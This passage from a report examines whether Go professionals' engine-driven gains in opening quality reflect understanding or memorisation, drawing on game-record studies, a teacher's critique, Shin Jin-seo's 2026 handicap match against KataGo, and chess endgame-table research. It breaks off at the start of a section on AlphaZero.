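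The paper concludes that people learned from the engine's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. That overstates what Leela Zero offered, since it gave no reasons either. A more modest reading is that professionals gained little from watching unexplained moves and a good deal from being able to try a different move and see how the engine's evaluation changed.

Players may have improved little in those nineteen months for other reasons. Few AlphaGo games were available, sixty of them only from the turn of 2017, and experts may need more than a year to absorb a new style. The timing therefore doesn't show that players could never have learned from the moves alone.

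### Openings before and after February 2017

Choi and colleagues measure improvement from February 2017, when an update to Leela added deep learning like AlphaGo's. They treat the updated Leela as the first program anybody could run that was stronger than the best humans. They analysed the first thirty moves of 24,973 games by 1,241 players. Before the update, the average opening move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent.

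The improvement behind that average built up steadily. When the researchers let the trend change at the release, quality rose by an extra 0.116 points every quarter, about seventeen times its earlier rate. On their fitted line, the gain over the old trend is about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the update, and it reaches 0.4 by the end of 2017 and 1.3 by the end of 2019. The choice between February and October therefore matters less than it first seems, because most of the improvement came after Leela Zero was out and the Korean national team was training with it.

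Serious mistakes became rarer. The researchers counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's win rate by ten points or more. Professionals made about one such error in every six openings before the release and about one in every nine afterwards, a fall of 33.7 per cent. The largest drop in win rate from a single move in a player's opening shrank by 21.9 per cent, from about 6.5 points to 5.1.

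At the same time, professionals' moves began to match the engine's more often. The match rate had been flat before Leela's release and rose after it, whether the comparison was with the engine's first choice or with any of its top three or top five moves. Professionals are not allowed to consult an engine during a game, so they must have learned these moves beforehand.

Because no records show who studied with an engine and how much, Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably differed in their use of it. Players under 27 in February 2017 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. When they split players into three age bands, the youngest gained 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle band gained 0.25 points more than the oldest. Younger players' moves also shifted more towards the engine's first choice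 (about three percentage points) than towards its top five (about two), as one would expect if they had looked up the best move.

Similarly, Chinese and South Korean players improved significantly more than Japanese players. AlphaGo played no match in Japan, and Google searches for it there scored 4 on a scale where China scored 100 and South Korea 92. An expert told the researchers that the Japanese regard Go as an art, which may have slowed the engines' acceptance.

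Both the strongest and the weakest players improved. The top tenth cut their gap by up to 44.8 per cent and those at the bottom by up to 49.3 per cent, so the difference between the two groups narrowed a little.

Choi and colleagues then extended their analysis from the first 30 moves to the first 180. Younger players improved more than older players by an average of 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180. Both averages include the opening. If younger players had gained on older ones only in the first 30 moves, the average over 180 moves would be 0.203 × 30/180, or 0.034. The higher figure implies that they also gained about 0.02 points a move from move 31 to move 180, a tenth of their advantage in the opening.

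### The objection from move 60

Tuesdaybornwhale, a Go teacher, argues that the figures are weak evidence about whether people have become better at Go, because the gains are so concentrated in the opening. The teacher notes that the 2023 study stops at move 60 because the earlier work had found no gain beyond that point. A game lasts about 240 moves, and the first 60 seldom decide it. Players mostly fill them with memorised joseki. In a typical tournament game, the teacher makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and those matter less on average than later ones. On this view, professionals' grades have gone up because they have memorised the corner sequences the engine rates highly, and they play as they did before in the part of the game where they have to think for themselves.

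Shin and colleagues had foreseen the idea that players were only memorising, and they ran five checks on it:

- They removed every move that equalled KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves still improved after 2016–17.
- They looked separately at each block of ten moves. Nearly every opening sequence is new to the record by move 21, so they reasoned that nobody could have memorised what came next, yet quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well.
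- They looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. Those replies improved too.
- They took only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before the engines appeared, so that a move copied from an engine would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

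The teacher argues that these checks are based on how chess works, where the whole position matters to the next move and a novel move can leave a player on unfamiliar ground. Early in a game of Go, the corners barely affect one another and players memorise them one at a time, so a new board position can consist entirely of familiar corners. The teacher cites a practice game that no longer matched any game in an 80,000-game database at move 7. At move 36, both players had still played only moves they had memorised for each corner.

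The second check therefore fails, since move 30 of a new game may be as rehearsed as move 5. The third has a similar weakness. In the early game, the engine often rates more than ten moves almost equally, and strong players know most of them. An opponent who "deviates" by playing the engine's fourth choice has probably only switched to another known line. The first check is weak for the same reason, because a player who has learned the engine's second choice scores 99 and still counts as disagreeing with the engine. The two checks on novelty don't help either, since they also compare the whole board.

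The objection to the statistics is sound, and the checks do not rule out memorised local play as the main source of the early gain. Whether it is the only source depends on what happened later in the game, and the teacher has probably misread the 2021 study on this point. The study found improvement in "Moves 1-50 for each player", which is the first hundred moves of the game, and none in each player's moves 51 to 140. The 2023 paper, which shares two authors with the 2021 study, cites that study for its limit of sixty moves, and this may be how the smaller number spread.

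Between moves 60 and 100, the corners have usually begun to interact, and the teacher says this is where players can no longer rely on memory. Some improvement there is hard to credit to joseki (standard corner sequences) alone, although the published curves show only averages and the gain may have been small by that stage. The teacher is also puzzled that the 2021 study shows players at their worst between moves 30 and 60, which should be an easy part of the game. But the study counts each player's moves separately, so these are moves 61 to 120 of the game, where the difficult decisions are supposed to be.

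### Why the opening may be where engines teach most

Another reply accepts that the gains were concentrated early in the game but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. Choi and colleagues expect the largest gains at the start because the board is almost empty, the choice of moves is widest, and players had relied on convention since they could not calculate the consequences. An engine therefore had the most to correct there. By the middle of the game there are fewer sensible moves, and a professional can work out where many of them lead.

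Shin, Kim and Kim add that middle-game positions differ greatly from game to game. A player who learns why an opening move is better can use the lesson in many games, while a correction at move 130 may never apply again. They suggest that professionals noticed this and spent their study time on the opening. If they are right, professionals did not improve in later moves because the middle game is hard to learn, with or without a teacher, rather than because they failed to understand what they learned earlier.

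The grading method could also be hiding some late improvement. The teacher notes that a one-point mistake lowers a player's win rate by ten to twenty percentage points while the game is close, but by very little once one side is far ahead, since a player at 10 per cent cannot lose fifteen. The teacher uses this to explain why the index exaggerates early mistakes, but it also means that real progress would barely register later in the game, when somebody is usually well ahead. Better openings add to the problem. If both players make fewer mistakes before move 100, the game is probably closer at that point, and each later mistake then lowers the win rate more than it used to. A flat curve after move 100 could therefore mean that players were losing fewer points on the board than before.

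This makes the flat curve weaker evidence that the late game did not improve, but it is not evidence that it did. The small advantage that younger players show after move 30 in Choi and colleagues' figures still fits the teacher's view fairly well.

### The engine as examiner

All three studies evaluate professionals' moves with an engine from the family that professionals study. A player who memorizes Leela Zero's opening moves and plays them gets a perfect score when Leela Zero is used to evaluate them. The 2023 study uses KataGo, a different program with similar opening preferences. Choi and colleagues treat the rising match rate as confirmation that players learned from the engine. It is good evidence that the moves came from the engine, but the match rate and the quality index are not independent measures, because a move that matches the engine's has a gap of zero by definition.

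Large differences in engine ratings are meaningful even though professionals now learn from engines. These programs beat every human, so a move that they rate much lower is almost certainly worse between players of their strength. But most of the improvement consists of moves that the engine rates only a point or two better, and a human who has to play the rest of the game may not be able to keep so small an edge.

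Choi and colleagues compared win rates, which don't depend on an engine's judgement of moves. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. After adjustments, including one for ranking, the increase is 2.4 percentage points, and the better quality of their openings accounts for 18.9 per cent of it. But the young group consists of players who were under 27 in February 2017, and over those five years its teenagers matured while many of the older players passed their best, so some of the shift would have happened without computers. Win rates between humans also show only relative improvement, not whether everybody improved, because one professional's win is another's loss.

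Other things may also have changed for all players after 2016, such as time limits or academy training. The best evidence that such changes don't explain the improvement is that the index barely moved between 1950 and 2015, though professional Go changed in many ways over that period. Cheating is also an unlikely cause, because the rise already appears in Choi and colleagues' data, which end in 2019, and in the Korean data, which end in March 2020, before the pandemic moved many matches online.

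Choi and colleagues also tested whether practising with any Go program would have led to the same improvement. Professionals did not improve after the release of Crazy Stone, an older program, in 2015. This is only weak evidence, because Crazy Stone played so far below professional level that professionals had little reason to practise with it.

No adjustment can provide a comparison group of professionals who never used engines, since the older players and the Japanese used them too, though less. Choi and colleagues point out that their comparisons should therefore understate the engines' effect. That holds if the groups differ only in their use of engines, but younger and older players also differ in how fast they learn in general. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025), an announcement from the University at Albany, says the findings "proved" that AI helps people learn.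 The timing, the soldiers and the match rate together make it very likely that engines caused most of the rise in the grades, but how much of that rise reflects understanding is a separate question.

### Data that would separate copying from learning

Researchers could use existing game records to settle much of the question of whether professionals have only memorised moves or learned something general. With KataGo's point estimates, they could measure how many points each move lost, using the same scale from the opening to the end of the game. If professionals have only memorised moves, they should lose as many points after about move 100 as they did in 2015. If they have learned something general, they should lose fewer, though the improvement may be smaller than in earlier moves.

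Researchers could also replace the whole-board test of novelty with a local one, sorting moves by whether the corner and its immediate surroundings had appeared in earlier games or engine analysis. If the memorisation account is right, moves should have improved only in familiar corners. A harder test would use positions where a popular engine sequence is wrong because of a stone elsewhere on the board. A player who has only copied the sequence will play it anyway and get a lower grade, while one who understands its purpose will change it.

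Records of how much each professional studied with an engine would let researchers compare people of the same age and strength, but Choi and colleagues could not obtain them. The strongest evidence would come from games against a fixed opponent. In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse estimated that Shin Jin-seo lost only about seven points of his 18.5-point starting advantage in the third game of his handicap match with KataGo. Komi is about seven points, so this would imply that Shin could have played a close game against KataGo with no handicap beyond the first move, an idea Morse called absurd and didn't believe. This is one game by the best player in the world, and no professional of 2015 played a comparable match to serve as a baseline. But the final score depends on all of a player's moves, including middle-game moves that nobody can prepare, and no engine has to grade them. A series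 of such matches, against the same version of KataGo and with the same handicap, would show whether professionals who study with engines lose fewer points than those who seldom do.

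## Whether Go professionals understand the moves they copy

Go professionals can get better engine scores by memorising the engine's moves or by learning to find similar ones themselves. To tell which they have done, researchers have to look at how the professionals study, what reasons they can give for the moves they have adopted, and how they play in positions they did not prepare.

### Studying with the answer already on the board

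Professionals now train every day with KataGo or a similar program, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, which summarises a February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. A session often begins with the player's own last game. The program marks its preferred move in each position. Where it differs from hers, she follows the replies to the engine's move, then the replies to her own to see how the engine would punish it. If neither line makes the reason clear, she has to guess what the engine's move gained, test the guess on a slightly changed position, and try another if the engine's estimate doesn't support it. She can also memorise the move without working out the reason for it.

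With an engine, a player knows that a move is good before she has any idea why. Professionals used to work in the opposite order. Someone proposed a move, colleagues argued about it, and it became standard if it kept working in tournaments.

It is hard to observe how much of the searching players do. A mid-dan amateur who commented on Karlsson's essay pointed to Michael Redmond's online streams as an example of how strong players use engines. Redmond follows the suggested variations a long way and relates them to similar positions he has seen before. Casual players, the commenter wrote, look for the move where the win rate drops and repeat what the engine would have played. Redmond teaches in public, though, so his streams may show more explaining than a typical professional does alone before a tournament. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) describes a more mechanical routine,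 in which players copy the engine's moves as closely as they can even when they don't understand the reasons for them.

*Article* (Laight, 2026), a post on a computer-chess forum, quotes the MIT Technology Review piece in which Michelle Kim found that neither Shin Jin-seo nor another leading professional, also named Kim, understands all of the engine's moves. The player Kim told her that the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" and that learning from it is not mainly a matter of reasoning.

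Korean fans call Shin "Shin-telligence" because his moves resemble an engine's more than any other player's do. Digital Watch gives his match rate as over 37 per cent, which is lower than the 40 per cent or so of professional moves since 1950 that matched KataGo's first choice in the study by Shin, Kim and colleagues. The two figures are hard to compare, because the study covers only the first sixty moves of each game, where players have memorised the most. A match rate also depends on how long the engine searched and how many moves were forced, such as recaptures.

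If the figure covers whole games, then in a game where Shin makes 110 moves, about 40 match the engine's first choice and about 70 don't. Many of those 70 are probably nearly as good. A player who had only memorised engine moves would have no good way to choose them, so the moves that don't match are better evidence about Shin's understanding than the ones that do.

### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The stone faces the centre and does not secure the corner, so an opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally beneath it, and live there. The defender blocks on one side and the invader pushes along the edge. After a few more moves the invader has a small living group worth roughly ten points, and the defender has a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

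Teachers used to tell students not to invade like this early in the game. The corner is worth about the same whenever the invader takes it, but the wall is worth most on an empty board, where it can support attacks or enclose a large area. Sensible players therefore waited until other stones had made the wall less useful.

AlphaGo's self-play games, which DeepMind published in 2017, contain many early 3-3 invasions, and later engines play them too. At first professionals knew only that a stronger player did this. They later compared the engine's sequence with the traditional one and found a difference near the end. In the traditional sequence, the invader plays two more moves on the second line, a diagonal move around the defender's stone (a hane) and a connection behind it. The defender has to answer both, and her answers make her wall solid. Engines usually leave these moves out and play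 elsewhere. The wall then has weak points and little room for eyes, the enclosed spaces a group needs to live, so the invader may be able to attack it later.

Players can use this reason beyond the sequence it came from. They know that the second-line moves give the opponent a solid wall, so the invader should play them only when she needs the points or the safety more than she minds the wall. A player who knows only the order of the moves will leave them out every time.

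Nate Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, draws a more general lesson from engine openings. He said people expected to copy the engine's new patterns, and they can, but they learned from its play that either side can leave almost any corner sequence halfway if another part of the board matters more. They also learned that a player can gain by choosing the order in which she probes different corners. By his count, only a couple of these corner sequences, called joseki, are so forcing that a player should nearly always finish them. If professionals have absorbed this, they can apply it to positions that no engine has shown them.

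A professional's fluent explanation of an engine move is weak evidence that they understand it. Anyone who already knows that the engine recommends the early 3-3 invasion will look for arguments in its favour and will probably find some. Before 2016, professionals argued just as fluently against it.

### Why points taught more than percentages

The early engines displayed only a win rate, which barely changes when a player who is far ahead loses a point. In his July 2026 match against KataGo, Shin started each game with two handicap stones, a lead of about 18.5 points and a win rate of 99 per cent. In the third game he gave back seven points and won by 11.5. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that his win rate never fell below 95 per cent. Someone who reviewed the game by win rate would find hardly any mistakes. With the point estimate, she could find the moves that lost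 the seven points and ask what was wrong with each.

An estimate in points also lets a player check her own judgement. Suppose she counts the board and thinks Black is four points ahead, but KataGo estimates a lead of one. She has overvalued something by three points, perhaps a loose framework in the centre, and she can move a stone or two to find out what. If the engine shows only a 60 per cent win rate, she has no reliable way to convert it into points and compare it with her count.

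Morse thinks humans are furthest behind engines in judgement. In his view, Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, but could calculate to two completely different positions, one winning by nine points and the other by seven, and be unable to tell which was which. If Morse is right, the engine's numbers help most with judgement, the part of the game that players find hardest to put into words.

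Practice with point estimates could therefore improve a player's judgement without giving her reasons for the moves. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who wrote KataGo and reached dan level, says that when he writes code he is almost proving a theorem, whereas in Go he relies on quick pattern recognition, some reading of variations and a lot of fuzzy judgement calls. Players worked this way long before engines existed. A professional can therefore understand an engine's move without being able to explain it.

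### Fewer corner sequences

If professionals were using engines to widen their repertoire, their corner play should have become more varied. Choi, Kang and colleagues, whose study of openings found that younger players gained the most, looked for this variety in *The dual edges of AI* (2025), using 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They counted patterns instead of rating single moves, defining a pattern as the first eight moves that the two players make alternately in one quarter of the board. They used only the first corner in which a fight begins, since stones there affect the choice of moves in the others. This left 52,507 games.

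The researchers calculated each pattern's share of the total for every year. The five most common patterns before Leela's release in February 2017 fell out of use soon after it. Four of the five most common patterns afterwards had previously been rare. The most common pattern after the release rose from almost 0 to 18.7 per cent of the total. The engine's win rate also stayed closer to even during the new patterns than during the old ones. Players want this from a joseki because neither side will agree to a sequence that leaves it worse off.

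They measured variety in two ways. The first is the combined share of the four commonest patterns, which had stayed between 8 and 13 per cent for about fifteen years and then rose to 37 per cent. The second is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here s_i is the share of pattern i. If all patterns were equally common, the index would equal one divided by their number. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to professionals going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

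These results can be consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin, Kim and colleagues found, because their index compares whole boards, and a new board can consist of familiar corners. Players can also leave a corner early, as Morse describes, which changes the whole board even though the moves already played in the corner are standard.

The eight-move definition probably overstates the loss of variety somewhat. Choi and colleagues drop corners where the moves do not alternate, which are often corners that a player left early and came back to. The definition also covers only the first eight moves, while some of the new sequences run past move fifty and branch many times.

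Even so, a tenfold rise in the index is far too large for these details to explain. It is less clear what the rise implies about understanding, because if there are only a few best ways to play a corner, players who understand corners perfectly will choose the same moves as players who copy. The researchers found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, which they cannot prepare. They are evidently recalling the corner moves during games, whether or not they worked out the reasons at home.

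Choi and colleagues think the strongest players understand more. They found that the top tenth of the professional ranking had moved further towards the new patterns than the bottom tenth. By 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those the top tenth played and 52.6 per cent of those the bottom tenth played. The same ten had made up about 4 and 2.5 per cent in 2003. The researchers argue that because an engine gives no reasons, a player needs great skill to see the point of a recommendation and to know how to continue after it.

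It is plausible that the best players learn more from the engine, but the top tenth would also show the greater concentration if they simply memorised more. They play for the most prize money, have the most time to prepare, and mostly meet opponents who have prepared just as thoroughly. The team's own study of openings also gives little support to the idea that the best learn more, since the weakest professionals improved there at least as much as the strongest.

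### Whether copying comes first

On one reading, Go players have always copied first and understood later. Students memorised joseki and replayed masters' games long before they could explain each move. When a leading player won with a new opening, rivals took it up within weeks, often before anyone had worked out why it was good. On this view, copying an engine is like copying a master, except that the engine is stronger. The 3-3 invasion fits this pattern, because players adopted the move, found the reason for it, and then applied that reason in other corners.

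The old masters could explain what they had intended by a move, and players not much weaker could prove them wrong. An engine can't explain its moves, and nobody is strong enough to overrule it often. But a student could ask a master only a few questions, while on KataGo she can try a hundred alternatives in an evening and get an estimate for each. For a player willing to do that work, the engine could well be the better teacher.

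Lee Sedol takes a much darker view. Laight's post quotes him as saying that he learned Go as an art, and that it stops being one "if you copy your moves from an answer key". This is partly a complaint about what Go is for, and better results would not answer it. But the comparison also suggests a problem with learning. A player who has seen the right move finds it natural, and she can easily mistake that feeling for the ability to find the move herself, as students can when they revise for an exam by reading the solutions.

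The Go teacher tuesdaybornwhale, who criticised the statistics on opening moves, has seen students copy engine moves. In 2020 the teacher began reviewing games for an online Go school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes, so students had no obvious motive to cheat. The teacher estimates that about half of them used an engine in at least one game anyway, and that one in ten did so habitually. Students who admitted it mostly blamed curiosity or laziness. They got stuck on a difficult move while the engine was already running on a second screen. Others wanted to look competent, and some used the engine to reject any move that lost more than a set number of points.

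The teacher was surprised that these students felt they were still in charge of their games, that the engine was helping them express their own ideas, and that they were improving. The teacher compares them to university students who can follow every line of a proof and then fail an exam of simple but unfamiliar questions. Something similar happens when people investigate cheating. They check the suspicious game with an engine, begin to see the engine's moves as natural, and conclude that a human could have found them.

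These are one teacher's estimates and impressions of amateur students, who could have the engine open during games. Professionals play their serious games without an engine, so every tournament game tests whether they can find good moves unaided. A professional who can only recognise good moves will lose to one who can find them.

The test is less strict than it looks, though, because professionals mostly play each other and may share the same weaknesses. In 2026 the world's best player faced a different kind of opponent.

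### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The match was three games in Seoul, on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, to mark ten years since Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Shin took Black and put two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo got only half a point of komi. Shin had five hours for each game and then thirty seconds a move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to move within twenty seconds. The Korean Go server Tygem ran it on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says it could weigh 26,000 variations in twenty seconds.

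The organisers also turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games. Wu trained KataGo partly on games in which one copy searched much more deeply than the other. The copy with the deeper search learned to play moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly, even if they are not the best moves in theory. KataGo can use these moves to catch up faster in a handicap game. Morse believes KataGo was less aggressive against Shin than it should have been because the organisers had turned these settings down.

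Before the match, Shin put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). His estimate is consistent with the record of FineArt, another strong engine, which gives professionals a two-stone handicap on the Fox server and, by Morse's account, wins about nine games in ten. But those games are casual, and both sides get a minute per move.

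| Game | Opening | Result | Points Shin lost from his 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo plays an approach nobody had prepared for | Shin resigns after 245 moves | All of them |
| 2 | A 53-move joseki that Shin had memorised | Shin wins by 4.5 points | About 14 |
| 3 | Shin leaves the line he had practised | Shin wins by 11.5 points | About 7 |

In game 1, KataGo's second move approached Black's corner from unusually far away. Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said in his television commentary that he had never seen the move in his life. Morse says Shin concluded that KataGo was playing to exploit him and not choosing the best moves, so he defended too much at first and later attacked too hard to compensate. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용* reports that Shin kept the advantage into the middle game, made a mistake at move 90, and ruined his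 position at move 102 by trying to surround a large White group in the centre. The strange opening may have unsettled him, but by the newspaper's account he lost the game in fighting that he could not have prepared for.

Shin was ready for the opening of game 2. He took the 4-4 point in the lower right, and KataGo invaded at 3-3. Shin could have ended the sequence simply, but he chose the long variation professionals call the AlphaGo joseki. The two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. This suited Shin, who had the lead, because it left KataGo less room to catch up.

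Memorised engine moves may never have worked better than they did here, partly because the opponent was KataGo. Shin had learned his responses from KataGo, which kept playing its preferred moves, so the game followed the line he had studied. Human opponents leave that line, sometimes on purpose. Morse notes that professionals with years of study still fall into one another's traps in this joseki. He adds that KataGo had no information about whom it was playing. Its estimate that the fight would be hard to handle was reasonable for an opponent seeing the position for the first time.

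Shin lost almost no points in the memorised corner, so he must have lost nearly all of his fourteen points on the rest of the board. He still won, partly through a fight. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting as far as possible, but when the centre became tense he cut White's large group in two. His estimated win rate dipped to 89 per cent when KataGo counterattacked, and he calculated his way through. Afterwards he said he had made the cut only because he saw on the clock that he had time to spare. Playing the corner from memory had settled it and left him more time to think later, which is the shift in time use that Choi and colleagues found across the profession.

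Game 3 is more informative about understanding. KataGo opened on the 3-4 point, as it often had in Shin's practice games. He told reporters that when he replied on the 3-4 point in the opposite corner, the games always went much the same way and his winning chances were very high. This time he spent two minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and chose a different 3-4 point because he wanted a new path. He said KataGo probably knew that path but he didn't. He came out of the opening with enough territory and a solid position, avoided large fights, and played his most convincing game of the three.

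That is evidence of understanding by this report's definition, because Shin left his preparation on purpose, had no engine, and lost half as many points as in the game where he had memorized a quarter of the board. The comparison is rough, since game 3 was quieter than game 2 and a player with an 18.5-point lead can choose simple moves that would not be good enough in an even game. Shin said himself that he would hardly beat an AI by defending if they started level.

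If Shin's chance of winning each game had really been 10 per cent, he would have had a less than 3 per cent chance of winning at least two of the three (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). So 10 per cent was probably too low for the conditions of this match, though nobody can say how much of the difference came from Shin's months of preparation, his five hours on the clock or KataGo's milder settings. Shin said he could not confidently claim that he would beat KataGo consistently at two stones.

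It is harder to say what the match implies about ten years of learning from engines. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan who commentated on it, told the Korea Times that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if players had not kept learning. Chosun Online reports a common estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to compete with today's KataGo. Combined with Shin's result at two stones, that estimate would make him stronger than the program that beat Lee 4–1, which few professionals would believe. But handicaps between two engines may not carry over to humans, and the KataGo that Shin faced was not playing at full strength.

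Morse heard that the sponsors want to hold the match every year against whoever is the world's top player at the time. Next time, they may let KataGo think during its opponent's turns and switch its handicap settings back on, while keeping the handicap at two stones. A stronger and less predictable KataGo would leave a player's memorised lines sooner.

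## How chess players use engine evaluations

Programmers began to compute chess endgame tables in the 1970s. These tables gave chess players perfect moves without explanations, decades before Go players had strong moves without explanations. Each table covers one set of remaining pieces, such as king and two bishops against king and knight, and holds every possible position of those pieces.

A program builds such a table backwards, starting from a list of every checkmate. It then finds each position from which a player can give one of those checkmates and labels it a win in one move. If all of a defender's moves lead to wins for the opponent, the defender's position is a loss. The program repeats these steps until it finds nothing new, and the remaining positions are draws. A user who looks up a position gets the result, the number of moves it takes with best play, and the best move. These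 results are exact, so a player has no reason to doubt a move they can't explain.

### What Roycroft could learn from a table

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, thought that such tables showed what was missing from computer advice. Two strong players, Berliner and Day, were upset when they faced a program that played from a table (Michie, 1985). They wanted to know its strategy, and the answer was always "It's in the table." The table had no entries for goals, risks or tactical ideas, so it couldn't provide the kind of advice a chess master gives, such as that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

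Michie and his colleagues then looked at whether an expert could work out the ideas for himself. Their subject was John Roycroft, whom *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls the world's foremost endgame scholar. They chose the ending of two bishops against a knight, for which the computer scientist Ken Thompson had computed a table in 1983. The table showed that the bishops generally win, although chess books had held that the defender could draw by reaching a certain set-up. The win can take as many as 66 moves, and a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the defender can still draw some of these lost positions.

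Roycroft studied the ending, and the researchers tested his play. He mastered at least part of it but could not master it all. Endings with complete tables are very good for testing understanding because researchers can grade every move exactly. The studies of Go professionals had to rely on an engine's estimates.

The researchers then studied queen against two bishops, an ending with about a hundred million positions that they thought even harder for people to understand. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases and comment on it. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the ending's complexity. The ten who didn't reply are weak evidence for this explanation, since grandmasters are busy and often ignore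 letters, but the three requests for privacy are slightly stronger evidence.

Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that a computer should hold its knowledge in a form that both computers and human brains can interpret. They called this the principle of symmetry, and thought it dangerous to automate air-traffic control or warnings of nuclear accidents without it. They also doubted that experts could supply the necessary concepts by describing what they do, because experts are confident that they can state their own rules but rarely can. Since apprentices learn mostly from well-chosen examples, Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote programs that derived rules from examples, and found that people who read the rules understood the subject better.

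Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, had already listed intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning, alongside accuracy, quantity and speed. He called the range of what people can use the "human window". *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, explains the idea for chess endings as a trade-off between memory and calculation. A program can look up each move in an enormous table and calculate almost nothing, or store a few rules and search an enormous number of positions. A person can do neither, and needs a moderate number of patterns and a moderate amount of calculation. On this account, Roycroft had to compress the table into patterns small enough to remember, and part of the ending could not be compressed that way.

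A competitor often has a much smaller task than Roycroft's. At the 1992 Linares tournament, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game overnight, which let them analyse the position before resuming. The position could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, an article from a computer-chess journal, Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won. He only had to beat one opponent from one position. According to the same article, the tables had otherwise hardly affected grandmaster play.

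### From +0.3 to a move on the board

Since then, preparing like Timman has become normal, though most of this preparation now concerns the opening. The engines' lead over people has also grown. TechSpot puts Stockfish at about 3650 on the Elo scale, which uses past results to predict future ones. That is nearly 800 points above the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, the world champion from 2013 to 2023. At that gap, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Players may not consult an engine during a game, so they have to remember what they learned from it.

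The Marshall Attack opening shows how players choose moves. Black offers a pawn at move 8 to attack White's king. If White takes it, White is a pawn ahead by move 12, but most of the white pieces on the other side of the board are still on their starting squares. White can avoid this by quietly advancing a pawn on the far left at move 8. Suppose an engine gives +0.30 if White accepts the pawn and +0.20 after the quiet move.

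An evaluation of +0.30 is about what engines give White at the start of the game for moving first, so White has kept a normal edge and nothing more. The chess website Lichess converts evaluations into winning chances with a curve fitted to games between people:

$$W = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,x}}$$

Here x is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. The formula gives 52.8 per cent for +0.30 and 51.8 per cent for +0.20. The move the engine rates higher therefore gains about one percentage point, or roughly one extra half-point in fifty games.

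That advantage disappears quickly if the better line is harder to play. If White makes a mistake that lowers the evaluation by one pawn, from +0.30 to −0.70, the winning chance falls by about nine percentage points, to 43.6 per cent. So if accepting the pawn raises the chance of such a mistake by more than ten percentage points, White should choose the quiet move. Garry Kasparov regularly avoided the Marshall, although he was comfortable in complicated positions. Black can reason the same way and accept a slightly worse evaluation to reach a position where White has to find several difficult moves in a row.

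Once a player has chosen an opening, she stores the moves in a file with a branch for each likely reply and reviews it until she can recall it. Some moves are easy to remember because the reason for them is simple. In one line of the Marshall, White brings a rook to e4 to swing it across the board and chase away Black's queen. Black answers by pushing the g-pawn two squares. The move looks absurd because it exposes Black's own king and lets White's bishop take the pawn, but if the bishop takes, Black's queen drops back from h3 to f5 and attacks the bishop and the rook at once. Anyone who has seen this once can use the idea in other positions. Other moves are in the file because the engine rated them slightly higher than the alternatives, such as a rook move rated 0.08 above another at move 19, and the player has to memorise them.

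TechSpot reports that masters often recall their first 10 to 20 moves instead of working them out, and that both players know from their engines that the line keeps the game level. Either player can leave the line at any time with a move that the engine ranked fourth. Such a move is usually a little worse, and a player who understands the purpose of her moves can often see why. A player who knows only the sequence remembers that the engine rated her position favorably, but has to work out why herself. She may still have most of her thinking time, which is an advantage over an opponent who has been working out moves since move 12.

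### What players took from AlphaZero

Chess players could not run DeepMind's AlphaZero, so it gave them more to imitate than to memorise. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) recount in *Computers and chess masters* that DeepMind released only ten of its games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. In January 2019 Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan published a book with many more games and analysis.

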